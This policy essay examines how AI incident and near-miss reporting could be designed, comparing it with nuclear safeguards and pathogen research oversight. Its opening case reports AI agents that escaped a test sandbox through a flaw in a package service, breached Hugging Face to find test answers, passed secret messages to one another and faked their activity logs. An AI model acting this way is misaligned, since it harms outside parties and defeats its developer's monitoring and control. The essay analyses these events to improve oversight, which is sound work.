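OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The models worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out. They then moved through OpenAI's research computers until they reached one that could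 connect to the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might store the answers to their test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

The agents coordinated with one another. About 1,200 of them found a message board where agents were leaving secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, whose report draws on METR's investigation. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs.

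Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, and announced the breach on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attackers were agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The first warning came from a party affected by the accident, as it had after Chernobyl.

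OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. What it knew then remains unclear, because it limited the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company had responded.

Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports, testified at a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later said that lawmakers had not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair reason to exclude an ordinary data theft, but a less convincing one for excluding an attack that a company's own models planned and carried out.

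The breach did not kill or injure anyone, so it probably could have qualified only as deception. There is a reasonable argument that it did, because agents that fake their activity logs deceive their developer in a way that weakens its monitoring, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The state's conclusion must then depend on whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, or on a broad reading of the exemption for evaluations. An exemption like the one for reactors would have been clearer. Under it, the escape would have been reportable even though it happened during a test, because OpenAI had planned for its models to hack targets inside the sandbox but not to leave it.

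A containment trigger could have produced a report sooner. The flaw in the package service made an escape possible before any agent reached Hugging Face, much as a hole in the storeroom wall makes theft possible. But to report the flaw then, OpenAI would have had to notice it before the agents got out.

California's governor had earlier vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted autonomously in ways no user had requested. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the breach. The governor's office replied that SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, allows for updates as threats evolve. But the annual review that the California Department of Technology must conduct covers the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer,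 but not the definition of an incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, calling it "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices, according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The state sued even though, by its own officials' reading, the company had no duty to report the attack.

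OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. This uncertainty has already affected reporting. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report on a later incident known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The law does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

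The Act's exemption for research has caused another dispute. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October, after Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December or January. People familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies, since both companies were running tests at the time. If the sceptics are right, the EU's duty would be weakest for unreleased models, which automated research improves first.

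The breach was also evidence about the models' capabilities. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) reports that AI safety experts took it as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. An incident report would have given a government that evidence, but only after the models had used the capability on a real company.

### Near misses

Hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants learn from near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends adding near misses to the mandatory reporting rules, along with incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. These changes would have made the Hugging Face escape reportable even if the agents had reached the internet and done nothing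 there.

GovAI also calls for better ways to trace an agent's actions to its developer, and for rules on which records companies must keep. These measures affect the reporting trigger, because a company can't report an incident if it doesn't know its own models caused it. Hugging Face, for example, stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours as well, which would protect companies that report early and candidly from some of the consequences.

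The main difficulty is deciding which near misses to report. A company may have thousands of agents at work at any time, and many will try a forbidden action and fail. Reporting every blocked attempt would make the serious cases hard to find. A workable limit, based on the reactor rule, could be for a developer to list its safety functions, such as isolating tests, monitoring agents, protecting weights and shutting a model down, and report any condition that could have prevented one of them from working, unless an independent backup was in place. The developer would not have to report a blocked attempt to reach the internet if there was a second barrier behind the first, but it would have to report that an agent had found a way through the only barrier, even if the agent had not gone through.

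This approach also covers discoveries that involve no misbehaviour. If a researcher found that agents could edit the logs used to monitor them, the company would have to report it even if no agent had yet edited them.

### Ortega's proposal

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier AI system. This is a form of safety case, which sets out claims and the evidence for each one, in this case to argue that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens one of the claims would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the event.

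Suppose a developer argues that its model poses no unacceptable cyber threat, partly because the model can't help a technical user who is not a security expert find and exploit flaws in a realistic setting. If such a user did so with the model's help, that would count as an incident, even if the user was a researcher and the target was a copy of a real system. The agency could then examine the model and the developer's records, coordinate an emergency response if necessary, and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

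Ortega justifies this by comparing AI with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens. He argues that accidents in each could kill thousands of people within months, and that AI may soon pose comparable dangers. Incident rules in those industries have clear criteria and include near misses, and he wants the same for AI. The comparison supports early reporting more strongly than it supports his definition, because a reactor operator checks events against a list written by the regulator, whereas an AI developer under his definition would check them against its own argument.

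As written, the proposal would have covered only part of the Hugging Face incident. Ortega limits it to publicly deployed systems, which excludes the unreleased model, although he accepts that developers could in principle write safety cases for internal deployment. The attack might still have weakened a claim about GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI had released that model with a safety case arguing that it could not carry out a serious attack without human help. Extending the duty to internal use would close the gap, because a safety case for the test itself would surely have claimed that the models could not leave the sandbox.

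The proposal's greatest strength is that "any event" can include a test result. In the earlier monthly testing example, a model's score on cyberattack tasks rose from 41% to 57% in seven months without any mishap. If the developer's case claimed that the model was too weak to help with an attack, those results would weaken the claim and start the 24-hour reporting period. Ortega's incident trigger can therefore also serve as a result trigger, which none of the AI laws described above can do.

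It works only if the case contains the right claims. A developer might accept that its model could help with an attack and argue that its filters block such requests. The model could then become much more capable without weakening the argument, until someone got past the filters or stole the weights. To catch rising capability, the government would have to require separate claims about what the model can do with its safeguards removed. It would also have to reject vague claims such as "the model provides limited help to attackers", because it is hard to tell when evidence has weakened them. A claim such as "the model completes fewer than 60% of these tasks" can be tested, so the day it fails is known.

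"Weakens" has no lower limit either. Almost every poor result lowers confidence in some claim a little, so a cautious developer could end up filing reports every day. The agency could instead ask for a report only when an event leaves a claim without enough support, just as a failed reactor part matters only if no backup works. But many small changes can together leave a claim without enough support, even if no single change does. The developer would need to add those changes together, as the running sum does for test scores.

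### Capabilities that rise without a mishap

An ordinary incident trigger reveals a dangerous capability only if a model uses the capability, a safeguard fails and someone notices. Requiring developers to report near misses as well could make a report much more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with a dangerous cyber capability has a 5% chance each month of causing a harmful incident that its developer notices. The chance of six months without a report is 0.95^6, or about 74%. If near misses happen ten times as often and the developer must report those too, there are eleven times as many reportable events, and the chance falls to 0.95^66, or about 3%.

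That calculation holds the safeguards constant. In practice, a company that builds better sandboxes will have fewer escapes, even as its models become more dangerous. A fall in reports could also mean that agents have become better at hiding what they do. Incident counts are therefore a poor measure of capability, although a single serious incident can be strong evidence of it.

Some dangers are also more likely than others to cause an accident before an attack. Agents that write and run software have many chances to hack something by accident, as the Hugging Face agents did to pass a test. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen has few comparable chances, because it can't grow a virus in the course of another task. Its knowledge will stay hidden until someone asks for it, so the first biological incident could be an attack.

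A decision instrument like the WHO's would catch more. Under an AI version, a company might have to report any event or finding that met at least two of four criteria: it could lead to serious harm, it was unexpected, its effects could spread beyond the company, and other developers' models probably share the problem. The Hugging Face breach was unexpected and spread beyond OpenAI, so it would qualify without any argument about deaths or deception. Test scores well above the forecast would also qualify, as both serious and unexpected.

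The duty might still not cover a capability that grew exactly as the developer had forecast. The capability would be serious but not unexpected, and while the developer kept the model to itself, it could argue that no effects would spread. Only one answer would then be yes, even though the developer had known for months that the model would become dangerous. An incident trigger can cover such growth only if it treats a test result as an event, as Ortega's does.

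## Reporting plans before work starts: facilities, experiments and internal AI use

A capability that grows as its developer forecast may never cause an incident, but the developer will have made plans that led to it. The developer will have reserved chips, approved lines of research and let staff use each new model. A plan trigger requires a report at one of these earlier points, before anyone knows the result. Nuclear safeguards and pathogen oversight both have such triggers, and the main difficulty in both fields has been deciding when a plan is definite enough to report.

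### When a state must declare a new nuclear plant

A state under safeguards gives the IAEA design information about each nuclear plant, such as its layout and how material will move through it. Inspectors use this to decide where to take measurements and put cameras. Iran's safeguards agreement requires the information "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced" but sets no date. The Subsidiary Arrangements, a more detailed set of documents that national legislatures do not have to ratify, set the date (Carnegie Endowment, 2009). Under the 1976 version of one provision, Code 3.1, a state normally had to report a new plant at least 180 days before the plant was due to receive nuclear material.

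A large plant takes years to build, so by then it could be almost finished. The IAEA found that this left too little time to prepare safeguards, and its Board changed the code in 1992. Under the modified version, a state must provide preliminary information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises construction, whichever comes first, and add detail as the design develops. Iran accepted the modified code in February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz.

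### Fordow

In March 2007 Iran told the IAEA that it was going back to the 180-day rule. The agency replied that neither side could change the Subsidiary Arrangements alone. On 21 September 2009 Iran wrote to the agency that it was building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, near Qom. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), inspectors who went there a month later found a plant at an advanced stage of construction, designed for about 3,000 centrifuges. It contained no centrifuges or nuclear material yet, and Iran planned to start operating it in 2011.

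Iran's letter was more than nine months early under the 180-day rule, which would have required a report by July 2010 if the first uranium had arrived on 1 January 2011. The modified code required a report when Iran decided to build. Iran said that its atomic energy organisation had received the site and begun construction in the second half of 2007, which would make the letter at least 20 months late.

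Even the 2007 date is disputed. The IAEA had satellite images of construction at Fordow between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Several governments told it that design work on the plant had started in 2006. According to the Federation of American Scientists, US, French and British intelligence agencies put the start of construction before March 2007. If they were right, Iran broke the modified code while it still accepted that the code applied. But the construction dates alone could not show when Iran decided to use the site for enrichment, because Iran said it had prepared the site as one of several emergency centres for various organisations and only later assigned it to enrichment. The IAEA therefore asked to see the original engineering drawings and to speak to the project manager.

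If each of the 3,000 centrifuges did about one separative work unit a year, the plant could turn uranium at 5% enrichment into a significant quantity at 90%, roughly enough for one bomb, in about six months. A report 180 days before the uranium arrived would therefore have given the IAEA about a year's warning before the plant could produce that much. A report in late 2007 would have given it more than three years.

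Early reporting also makes secrecy easier to recognise. Under the modified code, an undeclared building site is evidence of a breach whatever the builder intends to do there, while under the 180-day rule it is not evidence of one until the plant is nearly ready. A similar rule for AI could require a company to report every decision to give its staff a more capable model. An employee who revealed an unreported model would then expose a breach without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

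The modified code has been hard to enforce. In March 2009, before Iran disclosed Fordow, the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) concluded that Iran was acting inconsistently with the Subsidiary Arrangements. It added that this was hard to call a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, since the IAEA had accepted the old timing for some 22 years. The UN Security Council (2011) records that its 2010 resolution required Iran to apply the modified code. In February 2024 the IAEA reported another violation, after Iran began work on an undeclared reactor, according to FDD's *Iran Failed to Declare New Nuclear Facility, IAEA Reports* (2024).

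### Research that uses no nuclear material

Engineers can spend years developing a centrifuge without any uranium, and the original safeguards agreements did not require a state to declare such work. The Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's Board approved in 1997, fills part of this gap. A state that accepts the protocol must declare research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, authorises or controls, even if the work involves no nuclear material. Basic science is exempt. The state gives a general description of the work and its location, and updates the declaration every year. It must also describe its plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

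These declarations cover whole lines of work, so a state does not have to list every experiment or predict what it will find. Inspectors can also compare the declarations with what they see. Iran was not applying the protocol in 2009. When it said it had done no research on reprocessing, the IAEA could confirm this only for two facilities in Tehran.

An AI company could declare its research programmes, such as a project to have agents design training methods, in the same way. But a yearly update would be too slow, since agents' success rate on some research tasks doubled in seven months, according to OpenAI's figures. The protocol is also weakest on private research, which the state must make only "every reasonable effort" to report, and only for the most sensitive work, such as enrichment and reprocessing. Private companies do most frontier AI research, so an AI version would have to place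 the duty on them directly.

### Reviewing experiments before they begin

The US government's first general policy on dual-use research, from 2012, covered research based on a forecast of what it would produce. According to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, the policy applied to life-science research that, on current understanding, "can be reasonably anticipated" to produce knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. A 2014 policy gave research institutions their own part in the review.

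Most scientists never had to make the forecast, because both policies applied only to seven types of experiment on 15 listed agents and toxins. These included experiments that made an agent more harmful or resistant to treatment. According to ASPR, the government kept the scope narrow because many institutions had never done such reviews.

The University of Iowa's *Process for Institutional Review of Life Sciences Research* describes the steps of a review under the 2014 policy. The researcher made a first assessment. A committee at the institution then checked whether the work involved a listed agent and whether any of the seven experiment types applied. If both were true, the committee judged whether the research met the definition. The institution had 30 days to tell the funding agency the outcome. If the research met the definition, the committee also drafted a plan to reduce the risk.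 According to NIH, an institution that received federal support for life sciences had to assess work with the listed agents whoever paid for it.

*United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged these rules with a separate process for enhanced pandemic pathogens. It kept the "reasonably anticipated" standard but covered many more agents, including everything on the select agent list. It also required the funding department to do a further review of experiments that might create or enhance a pathogen able to cause a pandemic. The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, one day after President Trump signed an executive order that required agencies to revise or replace it and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research.

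The replacement took more than fourteen months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, drops the list of agents. It prohibits federal funding for work with any biological agent if the work "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include easier spread, a wider range of hosts and the re-creation of an extinct agent. Work that only has the potential for such an outcome can still receive funding after an independent review. "Potential" means that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

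The researcher first decides whether the policy applies and must confirm the decision in writing before applying for a grant. If the work might be covered, the researcher and the institution's committee weigh its risks and benefits. If the funder is interested, they prepare a fuller assessment, and the independent board then makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable. The board may audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that the policy does not apply. An institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years over a deliberately false statement. Researchers must also tell the funder if a project's aims change, and a separate duty applies if the results surprise them.

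Funding agencies had until 17 November to issue detailed guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The suspension under the 2025 order continues until the guidance and the review process are in place.

ASPR (2026) describes the new policy as a single, clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation worry about the policy's vague wording. The microbiologists' society ASM told CIDRAP that its broad categories could obstruct research on infectious disease. The critics are probably right that the new policy is less clear. Under the old rules, a scientist working with an unlisted bacterium knew at once that there was nothing to report, whereas now every grant applicant has to make a forecast. The weakness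 of the old rules was that a list can't include a virus that nobody has discovered yet.

The select agent regulations remain in force and apply regardless of who funds the research. They require approval for the drug-resistance experiments mentioned earlier, and also before a laboratory builds genetic material that encodes a toxin lethal at less than 100 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. These rules depend mainly on what researchers deliberately do, which is easier to establish than what they should have expected. The regulations are also a better legal model for AI companies, which don't need federal grants and so have little to fear from losing them.

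The 2026 prohibition does not cover purely computational biology unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. Otherwise, if a scientist uses an AI model to design a more dangerous virus, the policy does not apply until someone proposes to make the virus.

### What AI companies must report in advance

The EU's two-week notice for models above its training-compute threshold is the closest AI law comes to requiring providers to report plans, because they may have to give notice before a training run finishes, while other arrangements start later.

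On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government early access to certain models. According to R&D World (2026), the access lasts up to 30 days, down from 90, before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". The order covers models with strong cyber capabilities, as measured by a classified benchmark, so no one can tell whether it applies to a model until that model is finished or nearly finished.

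The 30 days of access are also counted back from release, by which time the company may have used the model for months. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, and the company announced the model on 7 April. Under the new arrangement, the government could have had access from 8 March, twelve days after internal use began. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before release, so the government's 30 days would have started after about five months. A longer period might be hard to agree because companies release models so often. One tracker cited by R&D World puts the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases in 2026 at 49 days.

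California and New York require large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers must also review their safeguards when they decide to release a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. Each developer also decides for itself when it has modified a model enough to require new disclosures.

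Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and then changes daily throughout February, with more training and new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the company regards each change as minor, it doesn't have to report them until the quarter ends. Even then it sends only a summary, without the underlying test results. This is the same problem as slow diversion, and a developer could address it the same way, by measuring the total change since the last version it reported.

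EU rules on internal use are less clear. The AI Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but for general-purpose models it refers only to placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that most internal use is still covered, because one of the Act's recitals treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Delaney and colleagues say only that the rules "arguably" cover internal use. The voluntary code of practice usefully asks companies to describe how they use a model to develop other models, but only in a report they owe when they place the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that when a model never leaves the company, regulators mainly see a high-level account of its safety procedures.

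Delaney and colleagues propose a common standard for all three sets of rules. A developer would ask three questions:

1. Does the internal system pose a higher risk than anything the developer has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or comes from a new kind of training?
2. If so, has the risk risen since the developer last argued that internal use was safe?
3. Have three months passed since the last report?

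If the answer to the first two questions is yes, the developer has 14 days to send an updated argument. Otherwise it reports every quarter, which catches small changes that have added up. The second question covers three kinds of evidence: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to cause harm, and what access and permissions it has. A developer would therefore have to report when it gave a model access to its training code, even if the model had not changed.

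This is the most workable of the existing designs, although one exemption looks too generous. Adding a single tool to a system the developer has already assessed does not by itself bring the system into scope. If a model fails at long cyberattacks only because it can't catch its own mistakes, one tool could be enough for it to succeed. The exemption would be safer if it applied only after the developer had rerun its main tests with the tool attached.

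The 14-day deadline is also slow compared with what companies can already do. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before letting staff use it, so someone had to approve internal use at a known time. A developer could send a one-page notice at that point and the full argument within 14 days, much as a laboratory reports a missing pathogen by telephone and sends the form later.

### Thousands of experiments with no single start

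A plan trigger suits AI because a company can report what it intends to do without knowing how capable the resulting model will be. The trigger also doesn't depend on good tests. A developer that is poor at eliciting a model's capabilities may badly underestimate them, but it still knows that it has given the model control of part of its research.

AI research, however, has no equivalent of a decision to build a plant, because it becomes automated through many small permissions. One team lets agents fix bugs, another lets them run tests overnight, and after a year the agents do most of the work although nobody decided that they should. OpenAI's agents overtook its researchers in total running time through a similarly gradual rise in use.

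Screening every AI experiment would take relatively few staff. If a company runs 5,000 experiments a month and a reviewer needs ten minutes to screen each one, the work takes about 830 hours a month, or five full-time staff, which a frontier developer can easily afford. Delay would be a much bigger obstacle. A biologist may reasonably wait 90 days for a decision on a project that will last several years, but an AI experiment may take an afternoon. A duty to give notice is therefore more practical than a duty to wait for approval, except perhaps for a few large decisions.

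The "reasonably anticipated" standard is a bigger problem because it can miss risk that adds up across many experiments. Suppose each experiment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a method that makes the next model dangerous. No researcher could reasonably anticipate that result from any one experiment, and the 2026 pathogen policy would class it as highly unlikely. A company that applied the standard to each experiment separately would therefore report none of them. But if it ran 1,000 independent experiments, the chance that at least one would produce such a method would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

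The company should therefore forecast the results of the research programme as a whole. It could estimate what its best model will probably be able to do in six months if the programme goes as planned. Trends in test scores give a rough estimate, although they fail when training methods change. Under the 2014 pathogen policy, a list determined who had to make a forecast. An AI rule could limit the damage from bad forecasts in a similar way, by listing a few events that always require a report and requiring the forecast as part of it. A company that underestimated its next model would still have to tell the government about the programme.

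### Which events to report

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests what such a list might include. It recommends that developers disclose which tasks their internal models do, how long the models work without human direction, and what share of the computing used to run models internally goes to those tasks. It also recommends publishing a few test scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The paper proposes these items for regular disclosure, but some could also serve as triggers.

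| Planned event | What fixes the date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff or agents get access to a more capable model | Approval of internal use | The model already exists |
| A model takes on a new research role | Removal of a human decision from that step | Roles grow informally |
| A model works with more autonomy | A change in its permissions or time limits | Average autonomy drifts without any decision |
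| AI-run research gets a larger share of computing | A budget decision or a level in usage records | No information about dangerous skills |

A model taking on a new research role is the most informative of these events, because it directly affects how soon the next model will arrive. It is hard to say when such a role begins, since researchers will ask a model for ideas long before it runs a research programme. A practical test is whether the model's choices take effect without a person's approval. By that test, an agent has taken over the selection of experiments once it picks and starts them itself, rather than only suggesting them. OpenAI's agents still did very little high-level planning in August 2026, so lawmakers could define this trigger before companies reach it. The list should also include generating training data for the next model and grading its safety tests, since a mistake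 or deliberate sabotage in either could carry over into later models.

A reporting rule can use AI agents' autonomy as a trigger if it refers to what the agents are permitted to do. The average time that agents work alone will rise a little every month, so there is no obvious day on which to report it. But a company decides on a particular day to let agents change a frontier model's training code without human review, and its access controls should record that decision. Charnock and colleagues propose disclosing the share of such changes that a human expert reviews. A fall in that share could reveal that a company still formally requires review but has stopped enforcing it.

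AI's share of computing is the easiest quantity to measure but the least informative about danger. Delaney and colleagues suggest comparing the computing used for experiments designed and coded by people with that used for experiments designed and coded by AI models. If the AI share started at 5% and doubled every six months, it would pass 10% after six months, 25% after about 14 and 50% after about 20. Reports at those levels would show a government how quickly the work was shifting to AI models. But a share can mislead when the total is growing. If a company triples its computing while the AI share falls from 20% to 10%, the computing used for AI-run experiments still grows by half, so the company should report the amount as well.

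Companies have a legitimate objection to disclosing these figures. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that competitors could learn of a new training run from them well before release, and that disclosure might push rivals to automate faster. This is a good argument against publishing the figures, but a weak one against a confidential report to a government, if the government can keep it secure.

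The rule should also follow the modified Code 3.1 by making the formal approval or the actual start, whichever comes first, the trigger for reporting. Otherwise a company could delay the report by calling months of heavy use a trial. Staff could still begin using a model in a new way without telling anyone, but a quarterly comparison of permissions and usage records would catch some of those cases.

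These events, like other measures of research speed, do not show that a model has become dangerous. The report should therefore include the company's fixed forecast of the next model's scores on tests of dangerous skills, and the dates when the company will run those tests.

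## Reporting unexpected results: virus experiments and capability evaluations

A developer's forecast may be wrong, so a government also needs to hear about results nobody predicted. The closest precedent is a condition in a US research grant. From 2014 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH, paid the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would spread to people. EcoHealth passed some of the work to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIAID did not expect the experiments to make a virus more dangerous, but it told EcoHealth what to do if one did.

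### The tenfold rule

In May 2016 NIAID asked EcoHealth whether its plan to make chimeric viruses, which combine parts of different viruses, fell under a government pause on funding gain-of-function research. EcoHealth replied that the new viruses were highly unlikely to cause disease. It offered to stop work and inform the agency if any of them grew much better than expected.

NIAID accepted the offer and set the limit in July, according to the *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), in which the health department (HHS) later barred EcoHealth from federal funding. If a chimera grew more than one log (a factor of ten) beyond the "parental backbone strain", EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with it and send the data to NIAID and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee. NIAID could therefore approve the work based on a forecast and still have some protection if the forecast was wrong.

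NIAID left the condition out of the 2017 award notice by mistake, then restored it in June 2018 with different wording. The new version compared growth with "wild type strains" and required EcoHealth to notify NIAID immediately, but no longer required it to stop. The new baseline was also vaguer, because a chimera has one parental backbone, while wild type strains can grow at different speeds.

### The mouse results and the dispute

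Similar chimeras had grown less well than the original virus in laboratory cells, and NIH gave this as one reason the funding pause did not apply. But The Intercept's *NIH Documents Provide New Evidence U.S. Funded Gain-of-Function Research in Wuhan* (2021) reports that the lungs of mice infected with the chimeras at times contained up to 10,000 times as much virus as those of mice infected with the parent strain. The gap was widest two and four days after infection and had closed by the end of the experiment.

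EcoHealth's report on the grant's fifth year described more severe effects. One chimera killed six of the eight mice infected with it, according to FactCheck.org's *Republicans Spin NIH Letter About Coronavirus Gain-of-Function Research* (2021). In a letter to Congress that October, NIH (2021) called the outcome unexpected and said EcoHealth had broken the terms of its grant by not reporting it right away. NIH also explained that these viruses could not have become the virus that causes COVID-19 because they are too distantly related to it.

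EcoHealth denied that it had broken the rule. Its objections appear in an appendix to HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit of the grants:

- The experiment had counted copies of the viral genome, which include dead and incomplete viruses, while "growth" normally refers to infectious virus.
- The difference was temporary, and there were too few mice to be sure of it.
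- EcoHealth had already described the same experiment in its fourth-year report in April 2018, and NIH had raised no concern.

The rule did not name a measurement, so the objection about genome copies is a fair criticism of it. The objection is a weaker excuse for not reporting, because a large rise in genome copies is still evidence of faster growth, and the report was meant to let NIH judge that evidence.

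The argument that the gap closed is even weaker. Suppose one virus multiplies tenfold a day and another a hundredfold, both starting from 1,000 copies and both limited to a billion. After two days the faster virus is ahead by a factor of 100, but after six days both have reached a billion, so a comparison on the last day would not show the difference in speed.

NIH's experts thought the two annual reports probably described different experiments. They asked for the original laboratory notebooks to check, but EcoHealth never obtained them from Wuhan. NIH's conduct does support part of EcoHealth's defence, because NIH had the fourth-year data in 2018 and did not object. HHS OIG agreed with NIH that an annual report is not an immediate notification, but found that NIH had never clearly explained how, or how soon, EcoHealth should notify it. EcoHealth also claimed that its award notice did not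 contain the phrase "immediately notify". The 2016 notice set no such deadline, but the 2018 notice, as HHS quotes it, required EcoHealth to notify officials "immediately".

EcoHealth's fifth-year report was due by the end of September 2019, but NIH did not receive it until 3 August 2021. EcoHealth said the online system had locked it out, but that did not match NIH's records. NIH did not ask for the report until July 2021, although departmental policy required it to follow up within 30 days of a missed deadline.

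HHS barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years in 2023, and EcoHealth for five years in January 2025. Its reasons included the late report, the missing notebooks, and doubts about whether EcoHealth had complied with the tenfold rule. The penalties were severe, but they came more than five years after the experiment. Complying would have done EcoHealth very little harm by comparison. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said that an earlier report would not have been a reason to panic.

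The auditors recommended that NIH define "immediate notification". NIH agreed and promised to act within 90 days of the audit's publication, but in July 2026 HHS OIG still listed the recommendation as open.

### Results that no list anticipates

A limit on growth covers only one way a virus can become more dangerous. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that they had accidentally produced an unusually lethal mousepox virus. It killed naturally resistant mice and even some vaccinated ones. Mousepox does not infect people, so a list of dangerous human pathogens would not have included it. The result was alarming because it suggested that a similar change might enable a human virus, such as smallpox, to overcome vaccination.

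A broader duty to reassess a project can cover such cases. The grant's tenfold limit was meant to prompt a second review, in which NIH would decide whether to change the research aims or require stricter biosafety measures. The 2026 pathogen policy applies both to work that aims at one of its seven outcomes and to work that "achieves" one. A project can therefore pass its first review and later come under the policy because of its results.

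AI developers could be required to report any result that would have changed an earlier decision if they had known it at the time. Suppose a company lets 500 staff use a model because it did poorly on cyberattack tests, and an engineer then finds that it can break into a well-defended network. The company should reconsider that access and report the finding, even if no list of reportable capabilities includes that skill. This standard is less precise than a numerical threshold, but it applies to capabilities for which nobody has written a test.

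### How a test score becomes a finding

Nobody can ethically test whether a model enables someone to carry out a biological attack from start to finish, so developers test parts of the process and judge the results together. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers focus on the steps that usually stop an attacker, such as obtaining materials or working out why a procedure has failed. It adds that a single evaluation will rarely show whether a model enables an attack, and that the field does not yet know which combination of results would.

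A score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Answering 40% of a set of laboratory questions correctly is a strong result if specialists in the field average 30%, though it may look weak on its own. For dangerous skills, developers often want to know the uplift, or how much more a person can do with the model than without it. They measure this by comparing how people with and without the model perform on the same harmless stand-in task.

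Small uplift studies are easy to misread. Suppose six of 20 novices succeed with a model's help and two of 20 succeed without it. The model appears to have tripled the success rate, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 24% of the time. By the usual statistical standard, the study hasn't shown that the model helps or that it is safe.

Elicitation can also change an evaluation's result. The nonprofit SecureBio combines several biology tests into one index. Its paper *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score lower than older ones from the same family because the newer models' safeguards refuse risky questions. A company that relied on these scores alone could conclude that its models were losing a dangerous skill. To measure the skill, it has to test a version that doesn't refuse.

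These difficulties make it much harder to rule a capability out than to show that it is present. One verified success shows that a model can do a task at least sometimes, but thirty failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of nearly 10%, and better prompts might raise the rate further. However, a company may need to point to only one missing skill to conclude that a model has not reached a threshold, while it needs evidence about every important step to conclude that the model has. A duty to report only proven capabilities would therefore leave many dangerous models unreported.

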